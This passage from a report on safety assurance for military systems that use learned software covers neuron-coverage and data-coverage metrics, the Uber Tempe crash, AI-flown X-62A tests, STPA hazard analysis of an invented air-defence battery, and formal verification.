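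Testers also can't assume that similar inputs will produce similar outputs, as engineers do when they test a missile at a few ranges and estimate its performance at others. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that a change too small for a person to see can make a well-trained network mislabel an image. Most similar images do get the same label, and people usually find the exceptions, called adversarial examples, by searching for them. But an enemy has good reason to search, and a tester can't safely let one image stand for all those that resemble it.

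### Counting neurons

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage:

neuron coverage = number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test ÷ total number of neurons.

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, it falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from zero to 0.75.

The tool altered images, for instance by changing the lighting, to activate more neurons and make the networks disagree. On average, its images achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random images. This result does not show that raising neuron coverage helps to find faults.

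Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage indicates a good test suite. They modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples so that the examples would also activate more neurons. They then produced 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that read digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. The table shows how often neuron coverage correlated with three properties of a good test suite.

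| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The researchers caution that they found a lack of correlation, not a cause, and they do not call the measure useless. Their "defects" were successful adversarial attacks, which may differ from the mistakes a weapon's network would make in bad weather. Still, the result is a strong argument against making high neuron coverage a goal. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier, more favourable results to the search for adversarial examples, which had probably found the faults without help from high coverage.

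Neuron coverage also shares the weakness branch coverage had in the invented battery's code. Suppose one neuron responds to merged tracks and another to heavy jamming. One test with merged tracks and another with heavy jamming would cover both neurons, even though neither test combined the two conditions. Counting pairs of neurons instead would be a huge task. One of the photograph classifiers in the study has 532,490 neurons, which form about 142 billion pairs.

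Researchers have since proposed many variants. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others measure how far the network's activity in a test differs from its activity in training. A 2023 measure called Neural Coverage (NLC) uses the spread of the neurons' outputs and how those outputs vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) calls NLC state of the art but finds basic problems with it.

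For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so a larger set of tests gets a worse score. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by as much as 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. The critics accept that it can guide a program that generates tests, which is probably the best current use for this family of measures. An assessor should not accept a high score from any of them as evidence that a network is safe.

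### Comparing the training data with the field

A different approach is to measure the data instead of the network. In 2021 Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker extended combinatorial coverage to data sets, according to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023). Ordinary t-way coverage compares a set of tests with every possible combination. For a network, it is more useful to know which combinations occur in operation but not in training, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) gives the formula for this "set difference", here applied to field and training data:

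SDCC_t = |F_t \ T_t| ÷ |F_t|.

F_t is the set of t-way combinations in the field data, T_t is the set in the training data, and F_t \ T_t is the set of combinations in the field data but not in the training data. A result of 0 means the training data contained every combination found in the field, and 1 means it contained none.

Suppose the developers of the invented battery add an infrared camera and train a network to recognise aircraft in its images. They describe each image by three features.

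| Data set (invented) | Light | Sky | View of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | day | clear | side-on |
| Training | day | cloudy | head-on |
| Training | night | clear | head-on |
| Field | day | clear | side-on |
| Field | night | cloudy | head-on |

For t = 1, the result is zero because the training data contains every individual value found in the field. For t = 2, it is 1/6 because one of the six pairs in the field data, night with a cloudy sky, is missing from the training data. For t = 3, it is 1/2 because one of the two complete combinations in the field data is missing from the training data.

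Developers can use this measure, unlike neuron coverage, to decide what to do next, which is to collect images of aircraft on cloudy nights. According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Lanus and colleagues found that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model, which is some evidence that the measure matters. But a missing combination doesn't always cause a mistake, since the network may work well on cloudy nights anyway. A result of zero also doesn't show that the network has learned the combinations, because the formula counts a pair as present even if it appears in only one image out of a million.

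The developers also have to choose the features. If they don't record whether an aircraft is releasing flares, the measure can't show that none of the aircraft in the training images were releasing them. Kim and colleagues describe a newer method, Input Domain Coverage, in which a second network learns the features from the images and testers measure coverage of combinations of those features. This coverage correlates strongly with finding faults, but an assessor may find the learned features much harder to interpret than "night" or "cloudy".

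### The Uber crash in Tempe

These measures apply to one network at a time, but a dangerous interaction can arise between perception and the rules that act on its results. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

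The software predicted an object's path from its label and from its earlier positions, called its tracking history. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
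| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles an hour. A separate rule then delayed braking for one second, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when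 the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it sounded an alarm and began planning a gradual slowdown.

Even without the delay, the car might not have stopped in time. According to the data, it was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit, or about 21 metres with the full grip that police measured. But if the software had kept her tracking history, it could have started braking several seconds earlier, when ordinary braking would probably have stopped the car in time.

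The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A tester who scored its labels one at a time might have accepted "bicycle" for a woman pushing a bicycle. The harm came largely from how often the label changed, which an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had also fitted its own emergency braking. This switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other and the brakes weren't designed to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

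The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators, and found that the software's design did not allow for jaywalkers. The crash can therefore largely be attributed to negligence and an obvious missing requirement, rather than to unforeseeable interactions. A test with someone wheeling a bicycle across a dark road might well have exposed the problem, but ordinary driving had not. Uber's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and none of the fleet's 37 earlier recorded crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved hitting a pedestrian. Even if the software had stayed the same throughout, the 3/n rule would have supported only an upper limit of about one such collision in 17,000 trips.

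After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the developer's claim about a crash it already knew in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the new version would handle a different combination of conditions.

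### An AI-flown fighter

Learned control is harder to score than perception, because each action changes the situation the software faces next. The best-known military tests of learned control involve the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified to imitate other aircraft. *ACE*, by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes the agency's Air Combat Evolution programme, in which AI agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights.

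The agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, agents from its own programme and DARPA's piloted 12 flights that month against simulated opponents. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that DARPA's programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023, when an agent first fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

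*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. If nothing had changed, 21 flights without a failure would have put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 13% per flight. If every flight used new software and the earlier flights counted for nothing, the last version would have a record of one flight, and the limit would be 95%. That limit is too high, because many of the changes may not have affected safety and much of the aircraft stayed the same, but nobody can say how much too high without knowing which changes affected safety.

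Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told Kohler that dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that the team could start testing AI in the air. The team was not trying to estimate a failure rate. The flights are good evidence that a crew can test learned control safely when a pilot can disconnect it, but much weaker evidence of how safe it would be without the pilot.

AI-controlled flights have continued since then. In May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carried Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In July 2026 AI agents began flying modified F-16s in a separate programme called VENOM, with pilots in the cockpit to monitor them (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

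In April 2026, an AI agent flew the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights. It used live data from an infrared sensor, whereas previous tests had relied heavily on simulated inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Real sensor data is often noisy and incomplete, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes, so these flights could reveal faulty interactions between perception and control that simulated inputs might hide.

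The figure of 27 intercepts comes from *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a press release from Lockheed Martin, which supplied the agent and the sensor. If every attempt succeeded and all were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10% per intercept. But intercepts on the same flight are not independent, and treating each flight as a single test would give a limit of 31% per flight.

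### What retraining does to old tests

The X-62A's designers made rapid change a priority. According to AFRL, a team could fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly the new version within hours. This works very well for improving an agent, but it leaves little evidence about how any one version behaves.

When a programmer edits a rule, colleagues can compare the two versions and trace which parts of the software use it. But retraining can slightly change every weight in a network, and nobody can tell from the new weights which inputs it will treat differently. Suppose the invented battery's image network mislabels 100 of 10,000 test images, and retraining it with pictures of cloudy nights reduces that to 50. Of those 50, 20 could be images that the old network labelled correctly. If all 20 show friendly fighters head-on, the network has acquired a dangerous weakness even though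 its error rate has halved. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of the images that only the retrained network mislabels, as well as its overall error rate.

Retraining the network can also make unchanged code less effective. Suppose the battery holds fire whenever the network is less than 90% confident in a label, and the old network's confidence was usually below that when it was wrong. If the retrained network makes fewer mistakes but is more confident in them, the rule will catch a smaller share of them. A test of the network alone would show an improvement, and the rule would still hold fire below 90%, as its programmer intended.

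Developers often retrain a network on the tests it failed. *DeepXplore* reports accuracy gains of up to 3% from retraining on images its tool generated. But a network's success on images it was trained on is weak evidence that it will handle new ones, so the developers need fresh tests. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that developers also have to recalculate any coverage measure that depends on the network's structure, which becomes a burden when they retrain often.

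Some evidence remains valid after retraining. Tests of the battery's launcher still count if the launcher hasn't changed. Tests of a separate safety device that limits what the network can do may also remain valid, although a retrained network could push the device into situations that the old one never reached. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the X-62A team tested rules of this kind in April 2026, designed to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding its operators' limits. Engineers may be able to prove properties of such rules, or of small networks, mathematically. But for the network as a whole, the cautious course is to stop training before the 30,000 failure-free tests begin and to restart the count after any retraining.

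### When the average is better

Supporters of learned systems argue that a network does not have to be perfect if it makes fewer mistakes than the people or hand-written code it replaces. In DARPA's earlier AlphaDogfight trials, algorithms went undefeated against a military pilot in simulated combat. Kendall said in late 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", and attributed this mainly to its faster reactions. When DefenseScoop reported on the real dogfights, the Pentagon had not said who won them. An agent in a dogfight also already knows that its opponent is hostile, so the test does not cover mistakes about who is hostile, which often start unintended engagements.

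If a learned system causes fewer unintended engagements than a human crew in actual use, refusing to field it because of its rare failures could lead to more deaths. But it is hard to know whether it does cause fewer, because averages can hide how failures coincide.

Suppose the invented battery's image network mislabels a friendly aircraft as hostile in one decision out of 1,000, and a separate check misses such a mistake in one out of 100. If these failures were independent, they would coincide in one decision out of 100,000. Now suppose both occur only under heavy jamming, which is present in 5% of decisions, and the check fails one time in five under jamming. Both average failure rates are unchanged, but the failures now coincide in one decision out of 5,000, which is 20 times as often.

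Measuring the whole battery instead of its parts avoids this error, but the result still depends on the operational profile. Suppose hand-written software wrongly fires once in 10,000 decisions, whatever the conditions, and a learned replacement errs only when the planted fault's five conditions coincide. The learned version makes a fifth as many errors under the developers' profile, but twice as many against the enemy who jams ten times as often. An assessor comparing the two versions would need their error rates under heavy jamming as well as their overall averages.

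## Analysing hazards in the way the weapon is controlled

Every kind of testing described so far needs a list of things to vary, and testers miss the six-condition variant of the battery's fault because "identical battery close by" is not on the list. Engineers can also look for dangerous interactions without running the weapon. Nancy Leveson of MIT, one of the critics of normal accident theory, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in how people and software control a system, as well as in failed parts.

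In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) describes an accident of the kind she wants the method to catch. US Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot had been told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile as a planned test. A rule in the software substituted another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed his instructions and no part of the aircraft had failed, but apparently nobody involved knew about the rule.

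In STPA, a controller is any person, organisation or program that gives commands, called control actions. It uses feedback about their effects to maintain a "process model", a picture of the current state of what it controls. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, calls the contents of this picture "beliefs". For software, a belief is only a stored value, such as "track 12: hostile". Leveson argues that accidents in complex systems often happen because the controller acts on a wrong picture. The Navy pilot believed a dummy would leave the aircraft, and Uber's software had stored a woman walking across the road as a stationary object.

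### The four steps on the invented battery

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. For the hypothetical battery, these are the destruction of an aircraft the commander did not intend to target, and damage to the base from an attack that gets through. They then name the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. The battery has two hazards. It could launch at something that is not an intended target (H1), or fail to launch in time at something that is (H2). They reverse each hazard to get a constraint that the design must enforce, such as "the battery must not launch at a friendly aircraft". The analysts also need H2 because a battery that never fired would satisfy that constraint.

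The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top and arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The table contains the same information.

| Controller (invented) | Control action | What it acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command post | Correct a track's label | Battery software | Target reports over the data link |
| Operator | Switch autonomous mode on or off | Battery software | Display and alarms |
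| Operator | Stop a launch | Battery software | Display and alarms |
| Operator | Restart the computer | Battery software | Running time, if displayed |
| Battery software | Fire | Launcher | Launcher status |
| Battery software | Sweep again | Radar | Tracks |
| Battery software | Question an aircraft | The aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers in code | Coded reply |

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. With seven control actions, they have 28 questions, and the next table shows the answers to eight of them.

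| How the action could be unsafe | "Fire" | "Sweep again" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | An incoming missile gets through (H2) | The software settles a label on too little data (H1) |
| Given wrongly | The battery launches at a friendly aircraft (H1) | The radar re-examines a missile that the battery should already have engaged (H2) |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The battery launches before a correction arrives (H1) | The sweep happens after the launch (H1) |
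| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply to a single command | Sweeps end before the software can tell two aircraft apart (H1) |

In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. For a launch at a friendly aircraft, they list the stored values that would lead the software to fire and look for ways each could be wrong or incomplete.

| What the software has stored | How this could mislead it | Condition responsible |
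|---|---|---|
| The track is hostile | The radar merged a fighter with a hostile aircraft, and the software labelled both hostile when they separated | Merged tracks |
| No identification reply matches the track | With no steady signal, the software looked for an old reply, and two drifting clocks spoiled the match | Intermittent signal, long time since restart |
| The command post has sent no correction | The correction is still on its way | Degraded link |
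| There is no time for more sweeps | A rule assumes this whenever jamming is heavy | Heavy jamming |

Working backwards from one command identified all five conditions of the planted fault without anyone testing any of the trillion combinations. An analyst could also find the timing problem without running the software, because the software waits two seconds for a correction that takes four.

The example makes the method look better than it is, because the fault was known before the analysis began. A real team would be most likely to miss the two clocks, because the diagram shows the battery software that contains them as a single box. An analyst who asked how matching by time could go wrong would find them only with help from someone who knew there were two.

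### Finding the neighbouring battery

In the variant that requires an identical battery nearby, the software tolerates the clock drift, so the analysts need another explanation for the missing reply. The software stores recent replies and processes each one as a response to an interrogation from its own identification unit. The analysts should identify the conditions under which a stored reply would not be such a response.

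The diagram has only one arrow leading to the aircraft's transponder, and it comes from the battery. In reality, a transponder replies to every friendly unit that queries it, including ships, fighters and other batteries. If another unit queried the same aircraft, the battery's memory could fill up with replies to that unit's queries. The problem would be worst if the other unit sent its queries on the same schedule, as an identical battery running the same software would.

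Analysts can begin this line of reasoning without thinking of a second battery, simply by asking who else can send a command to something the battery relies on. The developers' 20 conditions do not lead to that question, because they describe the surroundings of one battery. The analysis still needs someone to know how transponders behave, and someone to write down an assumption that seems too obvious to mention.

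### Methods that start from failed parts

Engineers have used two older methods for more than 50 years. In one, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system part by part, list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects upwards. They often score each failure to decide which to deal with first. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) multiply three scores from 1 to 5, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. In a car's collision-avoidance system, a failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125.

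To build a fault tree, engineers work backwards from an unwanted event, such as a launch at a friendly aircraft, repeatedly asking what could cause it. They join the causes with logical "and" and "or".

FMEA would probably miss the invented battery's fault. Analysts using it would find that the software hands the decision to the operator when the data link is lost or the identification signal is absent, which is safe. They might also list a degraded link, but its only effect is to delay corrections by three seconds, and the software waits long enough for them unless there is heavy jamming. Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA considers only a single cause of each effect. A fault tree can represent five conditions joined by "and", so it could describe the planted fault once somebody knew about it. But the method does not help engineers choose which causes to put in the tree, according to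 Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*.

### The missile defence analysis

Steven Pereira was the safety officer for the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which the Missile Defense Agency was assembling from radars, ships, command centres and interceptors. Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard worked for Safeware Engineering. Many parts of the system had begun as separate programmes, each with its own safety work. The agency wanted an independent assessment of the risks of joining them together, and it used a technique based on STPA.

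The hazard was an inadvertent launch. The team filled in a worksheet for every control action, a process Pereira and colleagues illustrate with a fictional interceptor system. In that system, the "fire enable" command makes a launch station start accepting launch orders. If nobody gives the command, nothing launches, which may be bad for the mission but does not contribute to this hazard. If a controller gives it wrongly or too early, the station is one step closer to a launch. The command cannot be stopped too soon because it is a single message.

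The analysts then looked for ways in which the command could go out wrongly. Two of their scenarios involve no failed component:

- The fire control computer sends "fire enable" when an operator declares weapons free and at least one track is active. Operators choose the rules for marking tracks inactive, and the designers had not properly considered what would happen if an operator switched off all of them. Old tracks would then stay active forever, and a mistaken "weapons free" would enable the launch station with no threat in the sky.
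- Crews periodically test the system with a simulated interceptor. If somebody connects a live interceptor, the launch station reports the change, but only after a short delay. During that delay, a "fire enable" meant for the test could reach a live launch station.

In her account of the same work, Leveson adds a scenario in which the computer sends "fire enable", then identifies the target as friendly and sends "fire disable" on a different channel. If the first message is delayed, the two arrive in reverse order and the station remains enabled. Either a failed component or a slow one could cause the delay.

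Ordinary tests could easily miss all three scenarios. An operator rarely switches off every rule, and the other two depend on short gaps between messages, as the 2003 blackout bug did. The analysts found the first scenario by reading the specification, noticing that it did not define an "active" track, and interviewing the developers.

Leveson (2019) reports in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* that two people who did not know the system completed the analysis in five months, and found so many paths to an inadvertent launch that deployment slipped by six months. Leveson invented the method, and presented these figures in slides some 14 years after the work. Pereira and colleagues give neither the team's size nor any delay, and report only that the results helped managers to decide which risks to accept and to plan measures against the rest. The published scenarios are good evidence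 of the kind of problem STPA finds, but the delay needs a second source before it can be good evidence of how serious the real problems were.

### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson claims that hundreds of evaluations have compared STPA with older methods and that all of them favour STPA. In one of her examples, a team of experts spent months or years analysing a recalled medical device with a version of FMEA and found more than 70 causes of accidents. One person with moderate expertise then used STPA and found more than 175 in weeks.

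Counts like these are hard to interpret, because an analyst can split one cause into several. A better test is whether the method finds something the analysts don't know. In an experiment for EPRI, an American electricity research institute, analysts applied STPA and four older methods to a nuclear plant where an accident had happened. The analysts did not know about the accident, and only STPA identified it. Two graduate students did the STPA work in two weeks.

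Leveson also describes navy escort vessels that collided with each other twice during tests. STPA found scenarios that fault trees and FMEA had missed, but an admiral rejected the findings because the navy had used its own risk method for 40 years. One of the vessels ran into a submarine within two months of entering service, in a way the analysis had described. An analysis that lists more scenarios is more likely to include whichever one occurs, so this match is hard to judge without knowing how many were listed.

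Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who had compared STPA with methods such as FMEA had created STPA or helped to develop it. When Sulaman and colleagues made their own comparison, on a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes, they found a much smaller difference between the methods.

| Hazards in the collision-avoidance system | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by FMEA | 21 |
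| Found by STPA | 22 |
| Found by both | 13 |
| Found only by STPA | 9 |
| Found only by FMEA | 8 |

The overlap depends on how one counts, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two of the FMEA hazards, so 11 of the 22 have no counterpart. The two analyses took about the same time. STPA gave more detailed causes, and every interaction hazard that only one method found came from STPA. FMEA found slightly more hazards of the whole system, which STPA's supporters would not have predicted.

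A different analyst applied each method, so the differences in results may reflect the analysts as much as the methods. The system was also fairly simple, and its description included so little human input that neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error. Even so, the study contradicts the claim that every comparison favours STPA. Its conclusion that the methods complement each other seems right, since either one alone would have missed more than a quarter of the known hazards.

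### Uncrewed and AI-controlled aircraft

McCafferty and Bumgardner, two US Air Force officials working at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, applied all four steps to a remotely piloted aircraft, a 1:8.5 scale model of the Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. They report in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* that their team examined 33 control actions and identified 73 ways these could be unsafe. In one, the pilot on the ground raises the flaps while the aircraft is flying slowly. The pilot might do this by mistake if the display showed the wrong airspeed or did not mark the stall speed.

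Drawing the diagram was useful in itself because it exposed false assumptions. Everyone on the team insisted that a roll command did not move the flaps, but the documentation suggested that it did. Only an engineer who knew the code could confirm that the team was right. The engineer who had programmed the controller explained that the command was in the code but someone had disabled it.

The method took significantly more time than the team's usual hazard analysis. To keep the work manageable, the team left out component failures and most commands inside the aircraft. They also excluded unsafe actions that depended on several failures or on another unsafe action. For example, they dropped a case in which the crew handed control to a guidance computer that was switched off, because it required wrong procedures, poor communication and an inattentive pilot at the same time. Excluding such cases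 is a sensible way to keep the list short, but it could remove the rare interactions this report is about. An assessor should ask to see what the analysts discarded.

McCafferty and Bumgardner also cite a 2023 study that applied STPA to an aircraft flown by a neural network. The first three steps do not depend on how a controller works, so analysts can carry them out for a network as easily as for a person. The fourth step is harder, because nobody can read a network's rules to learn why it might give a dangerous command. Analysts can still ask what happens to the rest of the system if it does. For the invented battery's image network, they could ask what the software stores when a label keeps changing, which is the question Uber's developers needed to ask. But Leveson argues that nuclear command systems should not use AI at all, because no analysis, including the newer kinds, can currently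 make it trustworthy.

### Whether it can replace exhaustive testing

STPA avoids the rapid growth in the number of cases that makes exhaustive testing impractical. The number of questions in its third step grows in proportion to the number of control actions, so an eighth control action would add four questions to the battery's 28, while one more condition with four values would quadruple the number of tests. Engineers can also start STPA before any code exists, and Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, recommends starting while the system is still a concept. At that stage, the battery's developers could have changed the two-second wait by editing a document. The missile defence analysts started just before deployment, when changes are slow and expensive.

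The method does not estimate probability, however. It can show that the battery might fire on a friendly fighter, but not whether it would do so once in 5,000 decisions or once in 5 million, so it cannot support the developers' claim. Its supporters see this as a strength. McCafferty and Bumgardner, following the handbook, argue that numbers give a false sense of accuracy, and found that without them the team could no longer dismiss a case by saying that the operator would never do that. Their argument has some merit, because an analyst who wrongly assumed that the battery's five conditions were independent might dismiss the combination as too rare to examine. In Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA, an attacker impersonating a sensor was given the highest severity but scored only 15 out of 125, because the analyst judged an attack very unlikely.

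But this is an argument against using *bad* probabilities to decide which hazards to examine. Estimating the error rate still takes failure-free tests.

The results also depend on the analysts, and Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two people given the same information are likely to reach different ones. Pereira and colleagues reply that STPA gives its users more guidance than a blank fault tree and a clear point at which to stop, when they have examined every control action. But analysts can reach that point with an incomplete diagram, and the battery's had only one arrow leading to the transponder. They can also reach it without having thought of every cause for each unsafe action.

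Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, addresses this last weakness with a formal structure for scenarios, intended partly to help reviewers find gaps. A fixed structure should make it easier to notice that nobody considered late feedback for a particular command, but it cannot reveal a controller that was left out of the control diagram.

A second team can partly check a hazard analysis by doing its own. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method*, published in 2021, had two teams independently analyse a conceptual autonomous ship with different methods, and recommended combining the methods. The overlap between two such lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed, though it doesn't identify them. In the collision-avoidance study, STPA found 13 of the 21 hazards on the FMEA list, or 62%. If the 22 hazards STPA found were also 62%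 of all hazards, the total would be about 36, six more than the two methods found between them. The true number is probably higher, because hazards that are obvious to one analyst tend to be obvious to the other.

Finally, STPA examines a description of the weapon rather than the weapon itself. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that they could not use it to determine whether engineers had built the system correctly or chosen batteries powerful enough for the motors. If the invented battery's documents specified a six-second wait under all conditions but the code set a two-second wait, the analysis could miss the fault.

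STPA cannot show that no dangerous combination remains. Exhaustive testing would show this, but nobody can carry it out, so an assessor has to compare STPA with the tests that a programme can run. STPA does well in that comparison because it can find conditions that nobody had listed, which helps testers decide where to look.

### Turning scenarios into tests

Abdulkhaleq, in a doctoral thesis on using STPA in software development, observes that safety engineers often work separately from programmers, and that many testing tools ignore the results of safety analysis. Linking the analysis to testing can be simple, because a scenario already specifies the conditions, their order and the outcome to prevent. A tester has to add only exact values and a way to judge the result. The table adds these for three of the battery's scenarios.

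| Scenario (invented) | Test | The battery fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A correction arrives after the wait has ended | Label a friendly aircraft hostile, set heavy jamming, and delay the correction by one second, then two, and so on up to six | It launches before the correction arrives |
| Clock drift spoils the match with a stored reply | Merge two tracks, interrupt the identification signal, and set the two clocks further apart in each run | The software discards a friendly aircraft's reply |
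| Another unit's questions fill the memory | Add a second questioner, first on a different schedule and then on the same one | The right reply disappears from memory |

Each test begins partway through the chain of events, so the testers don't have to wait for every earlier condition to arise. The first test would expose the fault within a few runs, far fewer than a covering array or random tests would need. But a tester who sets the software's state directly may create a state that could never occur in use. The developers should therefore confirm any failure with a complete run in which all five conditions arise naturally.

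Testers can also use the scenarios to improve the other tests, by adding the second questioner to the covering array as a condition and writing an assertion about the discarded reply. But tests built from scenarios, like those from the covering array, cannot count towards the 30,000 failure-free decisions.

Pereira and colleagues recommend updating the diagram and worksheets when the software changes, and assessing the differences. For the update that let the battery skip radar sweeps under heavy jamming, the analysts would have returned to the control action "sweep again" and asked whether the software could now stop sweeping too soon. That question would have led the developers to write a test that their regression suite lacked.

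## Proving properties of the software instead of testing them

STPA can show the invented battery's developers which launches to prevent. It cannot show whether the software prevents them in every case, but a proof sometimes can. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that software has a stated property, usually with a computer checking each step. One proof can cover a trillion combinations at once, just as a short proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even without anyone checking every pair.

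### A small proof about the battery

The operator must authorise the battery by switching on autonomous mode, after which it can fire without approval of each target. The developers want to prove that the launcher is never armed without a valid authorisation. This would be an invariant, a property that holds in every state the system can reach. If the battery can fire only when armed, proving the invariant shows that it cannot fire without authorisation.

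A model of the launcher and its authorisation needs only four states, because the authorisation is either absent or valid and the launcher is either idle or armed. The model starts with the authorisation absent and the launcher idle.

| Step (invented) | When it can happen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | At any time | Authorisation becomes valid |
| Arm | Only with a valid authorisation | Launcher becomes armed |
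| Fire | Only when armed | Launcher fires and returns to idle |
| Withdraw | At any time | Authorisation becomes absent |

A model checker tries every possible step from the first state, then from each new state, until no new ones appear. Here it would find that authorising, arming and then withdrawing authorisation leaves the launcher armed without authorisation. If the developers change the last rule so that withdrawing also returns the launcher to idle, the checker reaches only three states, none of them the forbidden one. This result covers every sequence of steps, however long.

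The model can be this small because abstraction merges states that differ only in ways that don't affect the property. None of the four rules depends on the weather or the jamming, so each state in the model can stand for all trillion combinations of the battery's 20 conditions. Testers who group conditions also assume that the differences within a group don't matter, but here the developers can check that assumption against the code. Where they are unsure what the code does, they can let the model include each possible behavior. This may cause false alarms, but if the model allows everything the software can do, an invariant that holds in the model also holds in the software.

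Theorem proving can establish the invariant by induction, without visiting any states. The invariant holds at the start because the launcher is idle. If it holds before a step, it also holds afterwards, because authorising makes the authorisation valid, arming requires a valid one, and firing and withdrawing both leave the launcher idle. It therefore holds after any number of steps. The same argument works for any number of launchers under one authorisation, whereas a model checker that tracked 40 launchers separately could have to check 2^41, or about 2.2 trillion, states. However, people usually have to work out much of the argument themselves.

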